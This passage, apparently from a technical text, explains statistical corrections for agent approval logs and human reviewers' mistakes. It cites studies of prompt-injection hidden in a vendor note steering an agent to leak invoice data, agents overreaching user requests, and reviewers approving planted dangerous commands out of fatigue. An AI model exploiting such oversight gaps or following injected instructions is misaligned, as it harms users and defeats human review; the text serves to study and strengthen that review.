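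Some actions never reach the log. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, defines the approval rate as approved proposals divided by reviewed proposals, and warns that leaving out rejections and timeouts makes an agent look better than it is. A log that keeps only executed actions has survivorship bias because it omits abandoned proposals. A shop that logged only the refunds it paid after review would find an approval rate of 100%. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to send an email, triggers a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the record contains only the sent email, the agent appears to have succeeded on the first attempt. The paper proposes measuring what fraction of the relevant actions and phases a record covers. Developers need to know this before they apply any of the corrections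 below, because actions missing from the log can't be reweighted.

### Weighting the reviewed cases

Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 refunds in a month, 800 small and 200 large. The software sends a random 10% of the small ones to the clerk, who approves 95% of those. She reviews all the large ones and approves half. The log then holds 280 verdicts, of which 76 + 100 = 176 are approvals, so the raw approval rate is 63%. If she had reviewed everything, she would have approved 760 small refunds and 100 large ones, which is 86%.

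*Importance weighting* corrects this by counting each reviewed case 1/e times, where e is its review probability. A reviewed small refund counts ten times and a large one once:

$$\frac{76 \times 10 + 100 \times 1}{1000} = 0.86.$$

The correction costs precision, because a few heavily weighted verdicts now determine most of the result. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted cases that would carry about as much information:

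$$\frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{1000^2}{80 \times 10^2 + 200 \times 1^2} \approx 122.$$

The formula is a rule of thumb, and here it understates the precision of the estimate. It assumes that verdicts vary as much among small refunds as among large ones, but the clerk approves nearly all the small ones. The standard error of the 86% is about 2 percentage points, compared with 3 for 122 verdicts drawn evenly from all refunds.

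A reward model that takes the amount as an input can learn the 95% and 50% rates from this log without weights. Developers need weights to estimate averages, such as a policy's overall performance, and to train models too simple to fit both groups. Large refunds make up 20% of the work but 71% of the verdicts, so without weights these simpler models will fit large refunds better than small ones.

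### The value of a new policy

A new policy also changes what the agent proposes, so the weight needs a second factor. Write μ(a | x) for the probability that the logging policy proposes action a in context x, π(a | x) for the same probability under the new policy, and q(x, a) for the clerk's approval rate. The value of the new policy is the average of Σₐ π(a | x) q(x, a) over contexts. An estimate from n logged proposals is

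$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid x_i)} \cdot \frac{R_i}{e(x_i,a_i)} \cdot y_i,$$

where Rᵢ is 1 if the clerk reviewed the proposal and 0 if not, and yᵢ is her verdict. To see why this works, take one action in one context. The old policy proposes it with probability μ, the clerk sees it with probability e, and she approves it at rate q. It therefore contributes μ × e × (π/μ) × (1/e) × q on average, which is πq, exactly the term in the new policy's value.

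Take the old policy and the approval rates from the cracked-kettle example. Suppose a new policy proposes full refunds, half refunds and refusals with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the clerk reviews them with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 1. A log of 1,000 complaints would look like this:

| | Full refund | Half refund | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by the old policy | 500 | 300 | 200 |
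| Reviewed | 100 | 150 | 200 |
| Approved | 90 | 90 | 60 |
| Weight for the change of policy | 1.6 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Weight for review | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Weighted approvals | 720 | 60 | 30 |

The weighted approvals add up to 810, so the new policy's estimated approval rate is 81%. This matches its true rate (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3). The raw approval rate in the log is 240 out of 450, or 53%.

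This formula combines two standard corrections. *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records* (2026) describes the closest published method, which evaluates policies that make a series of decisions when some logged rewards are missing and experts can supply a limited number of them. Importance weighting is difficult for long series because the ratios multiply. If a programming agent runs 200 commands and the new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to choose each command, the run gets a weight of about 190 million.

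### Doubly robust estimation

Weighting throws away the unreviewed cases. A fitted reward model q̂ can fill them in, but then any error in the model goes straight into the estimate. *Doubly robust* estimation starts from the model's predictions and uses the reviewed cases to correct them:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,a) + \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid x_i)} \cdot \frac{R_i}{e(x_i,a_i)}\big(y_i - \hat q(x_i,a_i)\big)\right].$$

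In the 1,000-refund example, suppose the policy is unchanged and the reward model wrongly predicts approval rates of 90% for small refunds and 60% for large ones. The model alone gives an overall estimate of 84%. For the 80 reviewed small refunds, it predicted 72 approvals but the clerk approved 76, a shortfall of 4 that becomes 40 after weighting. For the large refunds, it predicted 120 approvals but the clerk approved 100, an excess of 20. The net correction is therefore +20 approvals out of 1,000, which raises the estimate to 86%.

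The model also makes the estimate less sensitive to chance in the sampling. If the clerk had happened to receive 100 small refunds instead of 80 and had approved 95 of them, plain weighting would have estimated an impossible approval rate of 105%. The doubly robust estimate would have been 87%.

The estimator is right on average if the reward model is right, or if the probabilities are right. In an approval log "the probabilities" means both μ and e. The bias in one context is

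$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,\big(\hat q - q\big)\left(1 - \frac{\mu\, e}{\hat\mu\,\hat e}\right),$$

where hats mark the values that the developer used. Because the two errors multiply, a reward model that is 10 points too high and a product of probabilities that is off by 10% together cause an error of about one point.

Statisticians had long used this technique for incomplete data, and *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) applied it to evaluating policies from logged decisions. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) later compared it with earlier methods in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* and found that it gave less variable estimates and better policies. In their setting every logged action has a reward, so the review factor is an extension of their method.

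### Where weighting fails

Weighting can't help where the review probability is zero. A logging policy that always makes the same proposal in a given context causes the same problem, because nobody can infer the reward of an action that never occurred (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023, *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*). A reward model will still output a number for such cases, but it is extrapolating, and the doubly robust correction has no observed rewards to correct it with. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that zero probabilities are normal under selective labels, because the cases that people find easiest to turn down never produce an outcome. For example, people arrested for murder in New Hampshire may be ineligible for release before trial.

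Companies also deliberately leave some actions with no chance of review when they send only doubtful cases to a person. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for the policy that required the least human review to make a clinical-audit agent right 76% of the time, counting the human corrections. Two agents with almost equal accuracy on their own, 72.8% and 72.5%, needed human review of 39.2% and 29.6% of cases. The researchers could measure this because their test cases had reference answers. If a company used such a policy with a fixed confidence threshold, its log would have no verdicts on cases above the threshold, where the agent's confident mistakes would go uncorrected.

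Weighting also fails when whoever selects the cases relies on information that isn't in the log. Suppose a colleague who answers the phone chose the 80 reviewed small refunds, rather than a random draw. The colleague forwards a refund to the clerk when the customer sounds evasive, and nobody records the call. The clerk approves 40 of the 80 and would have approved all of the other 720, so the true approval rate for small refunds is still 95%. The weighted estimate for small refunds is 50%, which lowers the overall estimate from 86% to 50%. Doubly robust estimation doesn't help, because the reward model learned from the same 80 refunds.

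*Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that estimates of a policy's value remain unbiased if the missingness is ignorable, roughly meaning that it depends only on recorded facts, and can be biased otherwise. When the reward is the outcome, the clerk's own approvals cause this problem, because she rejects refunds over things she noticed that were not recorded. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) observes that much of the earlier work assumes that recorded facts explain such decisions.

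A review probability recorded in good faith may still be out of date. For example, the settings may require review of every large refund while the clerk gets through only two thirds of the queue. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) reports a simulation with language-model agents in which heavy load reduced the share of cases an auditor reached, but not the quality of its judgment on those cases. The auditor reached 65.6% of cases when it took them in order of arrival and 91.7% when it took the riskiest first. A developer who relied on a nominal 100% would give every case a weight of 1, when the average weight in the arrival-order queue should be about 1.5. Risk-based queues need more careful records, because the chance of review depends on both the risk score and how busy the auditor was.

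### Random audits

The most dependable remedy is to review some actions at random. If the shop sends a random 5% of its otherwise exempt refunds to the clerk, each audited refund counts as 20, and no hidden fact can influence which ones she sees. The method assumes that she judges an audited refund as she would any other, which is doubtful if the money has already gone out and her verdict changes nothing.

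Small audits prove little. If 720 refunds are exempt from review and the clerk finds nothing wrong with a random 36 of them, the shop can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 8% were bad. To lower that limit to 1%, the clerk would have to check about 300 refunds and find nothing wrong. Jarmak recommends sampling the cases that an automatic monitor didn't flag, taking extra samples from categories where the monitor is likely to fail, and then weighting the results to match the real mix of cases.

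*Optimal Expert Annotation* derives the audit probabilities that make an estimate most precise. For a simple average, the textbook rule is to sample each group in proportion to its size and to how much its verdicts vary. With 280 reviews, the shop would review about 22% of small refunds and 51% of large ones, and the standard error would fall from 2.1 to 1.6 points. But this isn't the best way to protect the shop's money, because 98 large refunds would go out unreviewed, and the clerk would have rejected about half of them.

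Audits supply only verdicts, so the shop has to pay some rejected refunds to learn how they would have turned out. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) calculates when this is worth doing in a simplified model where all applicants look alike. The rewards follow the threshold scheme for proposals, with an applicant's success replacing approval. If later rewards count for less, the best policy is lenient at first, because acceptances bring information, then becomes stricter as evidence accumulates and may eventually stop accepting altogether. If the goal is to maximize the long-run average reward, the best policy always accepts with some positive probability. This second result assumes an infinite future, over which the losses from any finite number of mistakes average out to zero. Ignoring such losses may be tolerable for €20 refunds, but the result doesn't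 justify letting an agent occasionally delete a customer database.

The third gap, actions that the old policy never proposed, needs an agent that occasionally tries something else. *Agentic Routing* (2026), a report by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes this for software that chooses which AI model should handle each step of a task. The software tries an alternative model on a sample of steps and records whether each choice was routine or exploratory. Later versions train on this log with importance weights or a doubly robust correction. The report claims cost savings of about 90% on one benchmark, but that result is for the simple starting version of the router, so it isn't evidence that the correction works. The rewards also come from automatic checks and running costs, not human approvals.

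### Differences between reviewers

Many companies' logs already contain something close to an experiment. If complaints go to whichever clerk is free, a strict clerk and a lenient one receive similar cases, so the lenient clerk's approvals show what would have happened if some of the refunds the strict clerk turned down had been approved. Researchers first used this approach with bail decisions, where courts assign judges more or less at random. Chen and colleagues treat the assignment as an *instrumental variable*, the economists' term for something that shifts a decision without otherwise affecting the result.

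Suppose the strict clerk approves 50% of large refunds, and 96% of those end without a dispute. The lenient clerk approves 80%, and 90% of hers do. As a share of all the refunds each received, 48% and 72% were both approved and free of disputes. With only two clerks, the formula of Chen and colleagues for the share of all large refunds that would end well becomes

$$\frac{P(\text{approved and fine} \mid \text{lenient}) - P(\text{approved and fine} \mid \text{strict})}{P(\text{approved} \mid \text{lenient}) - P(\text{approved} \mid \text{strict})} = \frac{0.72 - 0.48}{0.80 - 0.50} = 0.8.$$

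If both clerks handle equal numbers, about 92% of the refunds that the shop paid ended well. A developer who applied that figure to the rejected refunds would overestimate the share that would have ended well by 12 percentage points.

The method requires that clerks really differ in their decisions and that the assignment of cases to clerks doesn't depend on unrecorded facts. The method would fail if the shop sent angry customers to its most patient clerk. The clerk must also affect the outcome only through her decision. Chen and colleagues regard this as automatic in their model, but a clerk might also prevent disputes by writing kinder messages.

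The formula needs one more condition, which is harder to meet. Unrecorded facts that change how much the clerks differ must be unrelated, on average, to whether a refund would turn out well. Chen and colleagues prove that the formula is correct only if this holds, and they consider their conditions for an exact answer too strong. Clerks probably agree about plainly honest customers and disagree about doubtful ones, which would violate this condition. In that case, the 80% applies only to the doubtful refunds that the lenient clerk paid and the strict one didn't.

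### Bounds instead of a single estimate

A developer who doesn't trust such conditions can calculate the best and worst cases. Among the lenient clerk's large refunds, 72% were approved and ended well, and 20% have no outcome because she rejected them. The share that would have ended well is therefore between 72% and 92%. The strict clerk's record gives 48% to 98%. If assignment was random, both ranges describe the same kind of refunds, so the narrower one applies, and a more lenient third clerk might narrow it further. Chen and colleagues derive the tightest possible bounds for classifiers in this situation and present a training method that works with either an exact value or a range.

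Bounds without any assumptions are often too wide to use. In the first example, reviewers approved 176 refunds and did not review 720. If nobody knows how the software chose those 720, the true approval rate could be anywhere from 17.6% to 89.6%.

Even a wide range of possible outcomes can be enough to settle a decision. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) studies whether an algorithm could be more accurate without treating two groups of people less equally. It measures unfairness by the difference in how often each group gets a favourable decision. In some cases the data show that the existing algorithm does not offer the best available trade-off between accuracy and fairness, whatever the missing outcomes were. The paper then constructs a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair,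 also regardless of the missing outcomes. A shop in that position could change its algorithm without learning what would have happened if it had approved the refunds it rejected.

Getting a precise figure requires assuming that the recorded facts explain which outcomes are missing and that every kind of case has a real chance of being observed. The estimator uses inverse-probability weights much like those above. The results are theoretical, and applications to real data are still in preparation.

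### Cases on which reviewers agree

When weighting can't correct for missing outcomes, developers can use the reviewers' decisions as labels if the reviewers agree. For example, if every clerk rejects refunds for goods bought in another shop, a developer might label such refunds unacceptable. De-Arteaga and colleagues train a model to predict the human decision. If it predicts a chance of acceptance below 5%, they add the case to the training data with the human decision as its label. They then use inverse-probability weights for the remaining cases.

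The researchers tested this on 83,311 referrals to a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide which referrals to investigate, and only for those does the county record whether the child was moved out of the home within two years. The extra labels made no difference to overall performance on the real data, probably because few rejections were that predictable. The researchers also built an artificial version of the data in which call workers confidently and correctly dismissed many more referrals. A model trained only on the observed outcomes in this version did badly on the dismissed cases, and tests limited to observed outcomes didn't reveal the problem.

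Most logs contain only one reviewer per case, so they don't directly show whether reviewers agree. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) infer agreement by measuring how strongly each expert's past decisions influence a model's prediction. They count the experts as consistent if the model is confident and its confidence doesn't depend on one or two people. On the hotline data, this improved precision for high-risk cases whose danger the recorded outcome missed, such as a child at risk whom the authorities never removed from her home.

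Both methods assume that people who agree are right. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that experts may share a bias, and that the observed data generally can't show whether they do. The danger is greater in approval logs, where clerks agree perfectly if they all approve within four seconds. The 2018 method doesn't add labels for cases that people approve almost every time, and a developer should be wary of extending it to those cases without first correcting for reviewers' mistakes.

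The alternative is to leave the poorly covered cases to people. Gao and colleagues learn from past human decisions both a policy for the AI and a *router*, which sends each case to the AI or to a person. They use inverse-probability weights where past decisions varied, and a variant relies on human consistency where past decisions didn't vary. Another variant sends people the cases that are unlike anything in the log. In tests with real human responses and partly simulated data, the combined system earned higher rewards than people or the AI alone. A refund agent trained this way could pass unfamiliar complaints to the clerk, whose decisions would begin to fill the gap in the log.

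## Mistakes by reviewers and how to correct for them

Weighting and audits estimate what the clerk would have approved if she had seen every proposal, but they don't show whether she would have been right. Reviewers approve some actions they should have rejected and reject some they should have approved, and recent experiments have measured both kinds of mistake.

### Approvals of unsafe actions

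In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied approval screens by asking 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 actions each. Half of the actions were harmless and half broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

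Each group of 20 participants saw a different version of the prompt:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action as well | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a log in time order as well | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 s |
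| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last step only rearranged those facts, and its adjusted effect was 7.9 percentage points fewer approvals of unsafe actions, with a 95% interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. Participants with the fullest prompt also rejected more harmless actions, so some of the improvement may reflect general caution. But approvals fell by 31 points for unsafe actions and by 6 for harmless ones, so people also became better at telling them apart.

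Hossain and colleagues don't say whether they randomly assigned participants to the prompts. They also warn that professional reviewers, who rarely see a violation, may behave differently from volunteers who see one in half of their cases.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent doing everyday tasks through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, were *overreach*, meaning that they went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and asked the user about the rest. A third group first wrote standing rules that allowed, forbade or required asking about whole categories of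 action, such as spending money. When asked about an overreaching action, the first group approved it 40.3% of the time, the second 46.1% and the third 66.8%.

These figures don't show that writing rules makes people more lenient. The first two groups saw all seven overreaching actions, but people in the third saw only those they had set to "ask" in their own rules. Someone who had forbidden access to private data never got a prompt about it, so their likely rejections are missing from the 66.8%. The groups also differed in how many prompts they saw and when they made their decisions, and Yan added people to the third group after random assignment had ended.

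The missing prompts alone can't account for the gap. Of the 245 overreaching actions in the third group, the rules blocked 31 and let 15 run without a prompt. If the participants had also seen these 46 actions and had decided the others as they did, their approval rate would have been between 54% (rejecting all 46) and 73% (approving all 46), still above the other groups' rates. The cause could be the rules, the different mix of prompts or the people who joined late.

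Users can also find an overreaching action acceptable. In the group that decided on everything, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which the user hadn't requested but might well welcome. Only 21% approved a public post that the user was travelling. People's answers to questions that Yan asked before the task are a better guide to real mistakes. When prompted about overreaching actions that they had earlier said the agent should never take, people in the third group approved 24 of 56, though some may have changed their minds.

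### Automation bias and fatigue

Researchers who study automation bias often count only some of these mistakes. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a strict measure, which counts cases where a person first judges correctly and then abandons that judgment because of wrong machine output. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) counted people who switched from their first answer to follow incorrect advice, and found rates below 10% both at the US Military Academy and among the general public. A reviewer's false approval rate also includes the mistakes she would have made without any advice. An approval log can't separate these from the mistakes the advice caused, because the reviewer usually sees the agent's proposal before she has formed her own view.

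The size of the bias varies widely, so a developer can't use a false approval rate from somebody else's study. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. In a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology, reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 met the strict definition of harm from adopting its error.

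Small features of the review task can affect how many errors reviewers miss. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The experiment varied the quality of the first three suggestions, the work needed to correct an error and the pay for accuracy. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged. Bonuses had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, and this attitude predicted performance better than demographic factors. If the shop's clerk can approve with one click but has to type a reason for each rejection, this design probably raises her false approval rate.

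Fatigue is harder to establish. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the evidence on time pressure as inconclusive, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. For coding agents, most of the data come from companies that make them. Anthropic reports approval rates for permission prompts of 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Most requests are routine, so even careful users might approve 97% of them.

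Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous commands when asked to approve them, using 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

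The decline is consistent with fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached their fiftieth prompt may have been the fastest clickers from the start. The testers also weren't risking their own code, and Anthropic has an interest in the result, which it published to justify replacing most manual approvals with an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. That check became the default for new sessions on several paid plans in August 2026, so future logs from those users will contain fewer human decisions.

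If a reviewer's attention runs out, sending her more actions may make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions by coding agents. His simulated reviewer is perfect for a fixed number of reviews, after which her reliability falls by two percentage points per review until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, the system let through 57% of the dangerous actions when it sent her everything and 42% when it sent her 64% of the actions, the best setting. Nobody has observed an optimum like this in real reviewers. It follows from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges, and its position depends on the reviewer's capacity and on how well the software picks which actions to send. His reviewer also starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even when fresh.

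### The meaning of a mistake

Counting mistakes requires a standard of what is acceptable. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions as safe, needing approval or forbidden, in the roles of a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. He measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}},$$

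which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The result was 0.52. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 of the actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Three roles played by a model aren't three people, so this figure says little about how much human reviewers would disagree.

When clerks disagree in this way, one of them is not necessarily wrong, because two attentive clerks can have different views on how generous a shop should be. Before the shop can measure anyone's false approval rate, it has to decide whose judgment counts as correct, such as a manager's with the full order history and plenty of time. Otherwise the correction below will treat a difference in values as carelessness.

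### The corrected reward

Let *a* be the chance that the clerk approves an acceptable action and *b* her false approval rate, the chance that she approves an unacceptable one. If a proposed action is acceptable with probability q, she approves it with probability

$$P(Y = 1) = aq + b(1-q) = b + (a-b)\,q,$$

where Y is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, use the same equation for a person who misperceives successes and failures. Solving it for q suggests a reward that removes her mistakes on average:

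$$R = \frac{Y - b}{a - b}.$$

For an acceptable action, Y averages a, so R averages (a − b)/(a − b) = 1. For an unacceptable action, Y averages b, so R averages 0. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

With the plainest prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues, a is 0.917 and b is 0.55. An approval then gives a reward of 0.45/0.367 = 1.23, and a rejection gives −0.55/0.367 = −1.50. With the fullest prompt, an approval still gives 1.23, but a rejection gives only −0.39. The penalty for a rejection is larger than the reward for an approval when reviewers approve more than half of the bad actions, because each rejection must also account for bad actions they failed to reject.

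The same formula corrects an average. Weighting gave an approval rate of 86% for the shop's 1,000 refunds. If the clerk approves 98% of acceptable refunds and 50% of unacceptable ones, then (0.86 − 0.5)/(0.98 − 0.5) = 75% of the refunds were acceptable. The corrected reward can also replace the verdict y in the weighted and doubly robust formulas, as long as a and b describe the cases that the clerk reviewed.

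The price is noise. Subtracting b doesn't change the variance, but dividing by a − b does:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{(a-b)^2}.$$

The factor 1/(a − b)² is about 7.4 with the plainest prompt and 2.6 with the fullest. For an unacceptable action, the variance of the corrected reward is 1.84 with the plainest prompt and 0.48 with the fullest, so the shop would need 3.8 times as many decisions with the plainest prompt to estimate that action's reward equally well. The fullest prompt takes about twice as long to read, but it still gives almost twice as much information per minute about unacceptable actions, though slightly less about acceptable ones.

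With very careless reviewers, the correction is useless in practice. Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. Even if they had approved every safe command, a − b would be only 0.136, and the factor would be 54. After 50 prompts, they caught only about 5% of the dangerous commands, so on the same assumption the factor would be 400. When a = b, the reviewer's verdict contains no information about the action, and the formula divides by zero.

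Developers can avoid the large positive and negative rewards by fitting a reward model whose output q̂ estimates the probability that an action is acceptable. They convert q̂ into a predicted approval rate, b + (a − b)q̂, and train the model on the clerk's verdicts with the usual cross-entropy loss. The policy then receives q̂ as its reward, which stays between 0 and 1. This method doesn't add information to the verdicts, so developers still need far more of them when the clerk is careless.

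### When constant errors matter

If a and b are the same for every action and a is larger than b, the clerk's mistakes don't change which action has the highest expected reward. Suppose the 90%, 60% and 30% for the cracked kettle are the true chances that a full refund, a half refund and a refusal are acceptable. A clerk with the error rates of the plainest prompt would approve them 88%, 77% and 66% of the time. The order is the same, but the gap between each action and the next shrinks from 30 points to 11.

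The smaller gaps matter once training includes a KL penalty. With β = 0.1 and the original starting policy, true rewards raise the probability of a full refund from 0.5 to 0.97. The clerk's uncorrected approvals raise it only to 0.80, because the penalty stays the same while the rewards have become less distinct. Training on raw approvals with a penalty weight of β gives the same policy as training on the corrected reward with the larger weight β/(a − b):

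$$\mathbb{E}[Y] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}} = b + (a-b)\left(\mathbb{E}[R] - \frac{\beta}{a-b}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\right).$$

A developer who keeps the raw reward can therefore correct for mistakes made at constant rates by multiplying β by a − b. A developer who tunes β by trial and error may already have done this without knowing it. Wrong values for a and b don't change the ranking either, as long as the developer uses the same values throughout and the assumed a is larger than the assumed b.

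The option to make no proposal is an exception, because its reward stays at 0. Suppose the shop wants the agent to propose only actions that are at least 70% likely to be acceptable. If the shop applies that threshold to the clerk's raw approval rate, half refunds pass, because she approves 77% of them although only 60% are acceptable. The equivalent threshold for the raw approval rate is 0.55 + 0.367 × 0.7, or about 81%. Without this adjustment, a lenient clerk makes the agent propose too many actions, even if she is equally lenient about everything.

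### When errors change the ranking

Correction matters most when reviewers' error rates differ between actions. Suppose a strict clerk reviews full refunds and a lenient one reviews half refunds. The strict clerk approves 95% of acceptable proposals and 20% of unacceptable ones, while the lenient clerk approves 98% and 70%. If 80% of the full refunds and 60% of the half refunds are acceptable, the logged approval rates are 80% and 87%. A policy trained on the raw log learns to prefer half refunds. Correcting the rewards with each clerk's own error rates gives averages of 0.8 and 0.6, which correctly rank full refunds first.

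Workload can distort rewards in the same way, even when reviewers don't differ from one another. Commands that publish finished software tend to come late in a session, after the programmer has clicked through dozens of prompts. If programmers catch 17% of bad commands early and 5% late, as in Anthropic's test, and approve every good one, early commands that are acceptable 90% of the time earn an average raw reward of 0.983. Late commands earn more, 0.988, even if only 75% of them are acceptable. Correcting for this requires a log of how many prompts the reviewer had already seen before each decision.

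Some violations are also easier to recognise than others. Hossain and colleagues distinguished violations visible in the request itself from those that depend on earlier steps, such as the file of raw invoice rows. With the chronological log, participants approved 10 of 40 visible violations (25%) and 29 of 80 that depended on earlier steps (36%). With the fullest prompt, the figures were 18% and 28%. A single value of b for all violations would leave some reward for those that are harder to see. The samples are small, but people are unlikely to catch every kind of violation equally well.

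The value of a can also differ between kinds of action. If the clerk regularly rejects correct refunds that are requested for unusual reasons, such as a faulty part she has never heard of, an agent trained on her raw approvals learns to avoid those refunds. A correction based on her behaviour in common cases would not help, because it assumes she recognises a good unusual refund as readily as a good ordinary one.

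### Estimating the error rates

The most direct way to estimate a and b is to give reviewers cases with known answers. If a manager prepares 100 unacceptable refunds and the clerk approves 20 of them, b is about 0.2, with a margin of error of 0.08. Acceptable test cases can be used to estimate a in the same way. Anthropic's planted command, which could not run, is an example of this method.

The test cases have to resemble real mistakes. Anthropic used clearly dangerous commands, and reviewers would probably catch even fewer subtle ones. Reviewers who know they are in a study may also pay more attention than usual. Test cases should be rare, since a clerk who sees a bad refund in every second case will look harder than one who sees one a week. The shop should place the test cases at random points in the working day to find out whether fatigue raises b.

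Separate estimates for every group soon require many test cases. Five clerks and four kinds of action make twenty combinations, and 100 bad test cases for each come to 2,000. At fifty complaints a day, the shop takes forty days to receive that many ordinary cases. It can instead assume that each clerk is equally strict or lenient across all kinds of action and that each kind is equally easy or hard for all clerks. It then needs to estimate eight numbers for b instead of twenty, but it may miss a clerk who is careless about only one kind of refund.

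#### Checking past decisions

A manager can also check decisions from the log, but she has to include rejections. Suppose the clerk approved 900 proposals and rejected 100. The manager examines a random 90 of the approvals and finds that 9 were unacceptable, which suggests that 90 of the 900 were unacceptable. She then finds that 70 of the rejected proposals were unacceptable.

The clerk approved 90 of the 160 unacceptable proposals, so her false approval rate is 56%. The error rate among her approvals is much lower, at 10%, only because most of the proposals were acceptable. She also approved 810 of the 840 acceptable ones, so *a* is about 0.96. Many companies check only approved actions, so they cannot estimate either rate.

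#### Repeated review

Without known answers, a shop can estimate its clerks' error rates by giving the same cases to several of them, but it needs at least three. With two clerks, there are five unknowns, namely the share of acceptable cases, s, and two error rates for each clerk. The possible pairs of verdicts (both approve, both reject, only the first approves, only the second approves) give only three independent pieces of information. With a third clerk, there are seven unknowns and seven independent pieces of information.

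The usual method is the *Dawid–Skene model*, which the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. It assumes that each case has one true answer and that, given that answer, reviewers make their mistakes independently. A computer program starts by guessing how likely each case is to be acceptable, for instance from the share of clerks who approved it. It then alternates between two calculations until the numbers settle:

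- It estimates each clerk's a and b as her approval rates for acceptable and unacceptable cases, counting a case with a 70% chance of being acceptable as 0.7 of an acceptable case and 0.3 of an unacceptable one.
- It uses those rates, s and the clerks' verdicts to update the probability that each case is acceptable.

The second calculation is Bayes' rule. Suppose 80% of all cases are acceptable, and two lenient clerks each have a = 0.98 and b = 0.8, while a strict one has a = 0.9 and b = 0.1. If the lenient clerks approve a refund and the strict one rejects it, the probability that it is acceptable is

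$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.98 \times 0.98 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.98 \times 0.98 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.9} \approx 0.40.$$

A majority vote would have counted it as acceptable. The model gives more weight to the strict clerk because her rejections are much better evidence than the other two reviewers' approvals.

Fitting the model doesn't show which of its two groups is the acceptable one, because swapping the groups, and a with b for every clerk, gives an equally good fit to the verdicts. To identify the acceptable group, a developer has to assume that most clerks do better than chance.

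Independence is the more serious problem. For two clerks, the covariance of their verdicts under the model is

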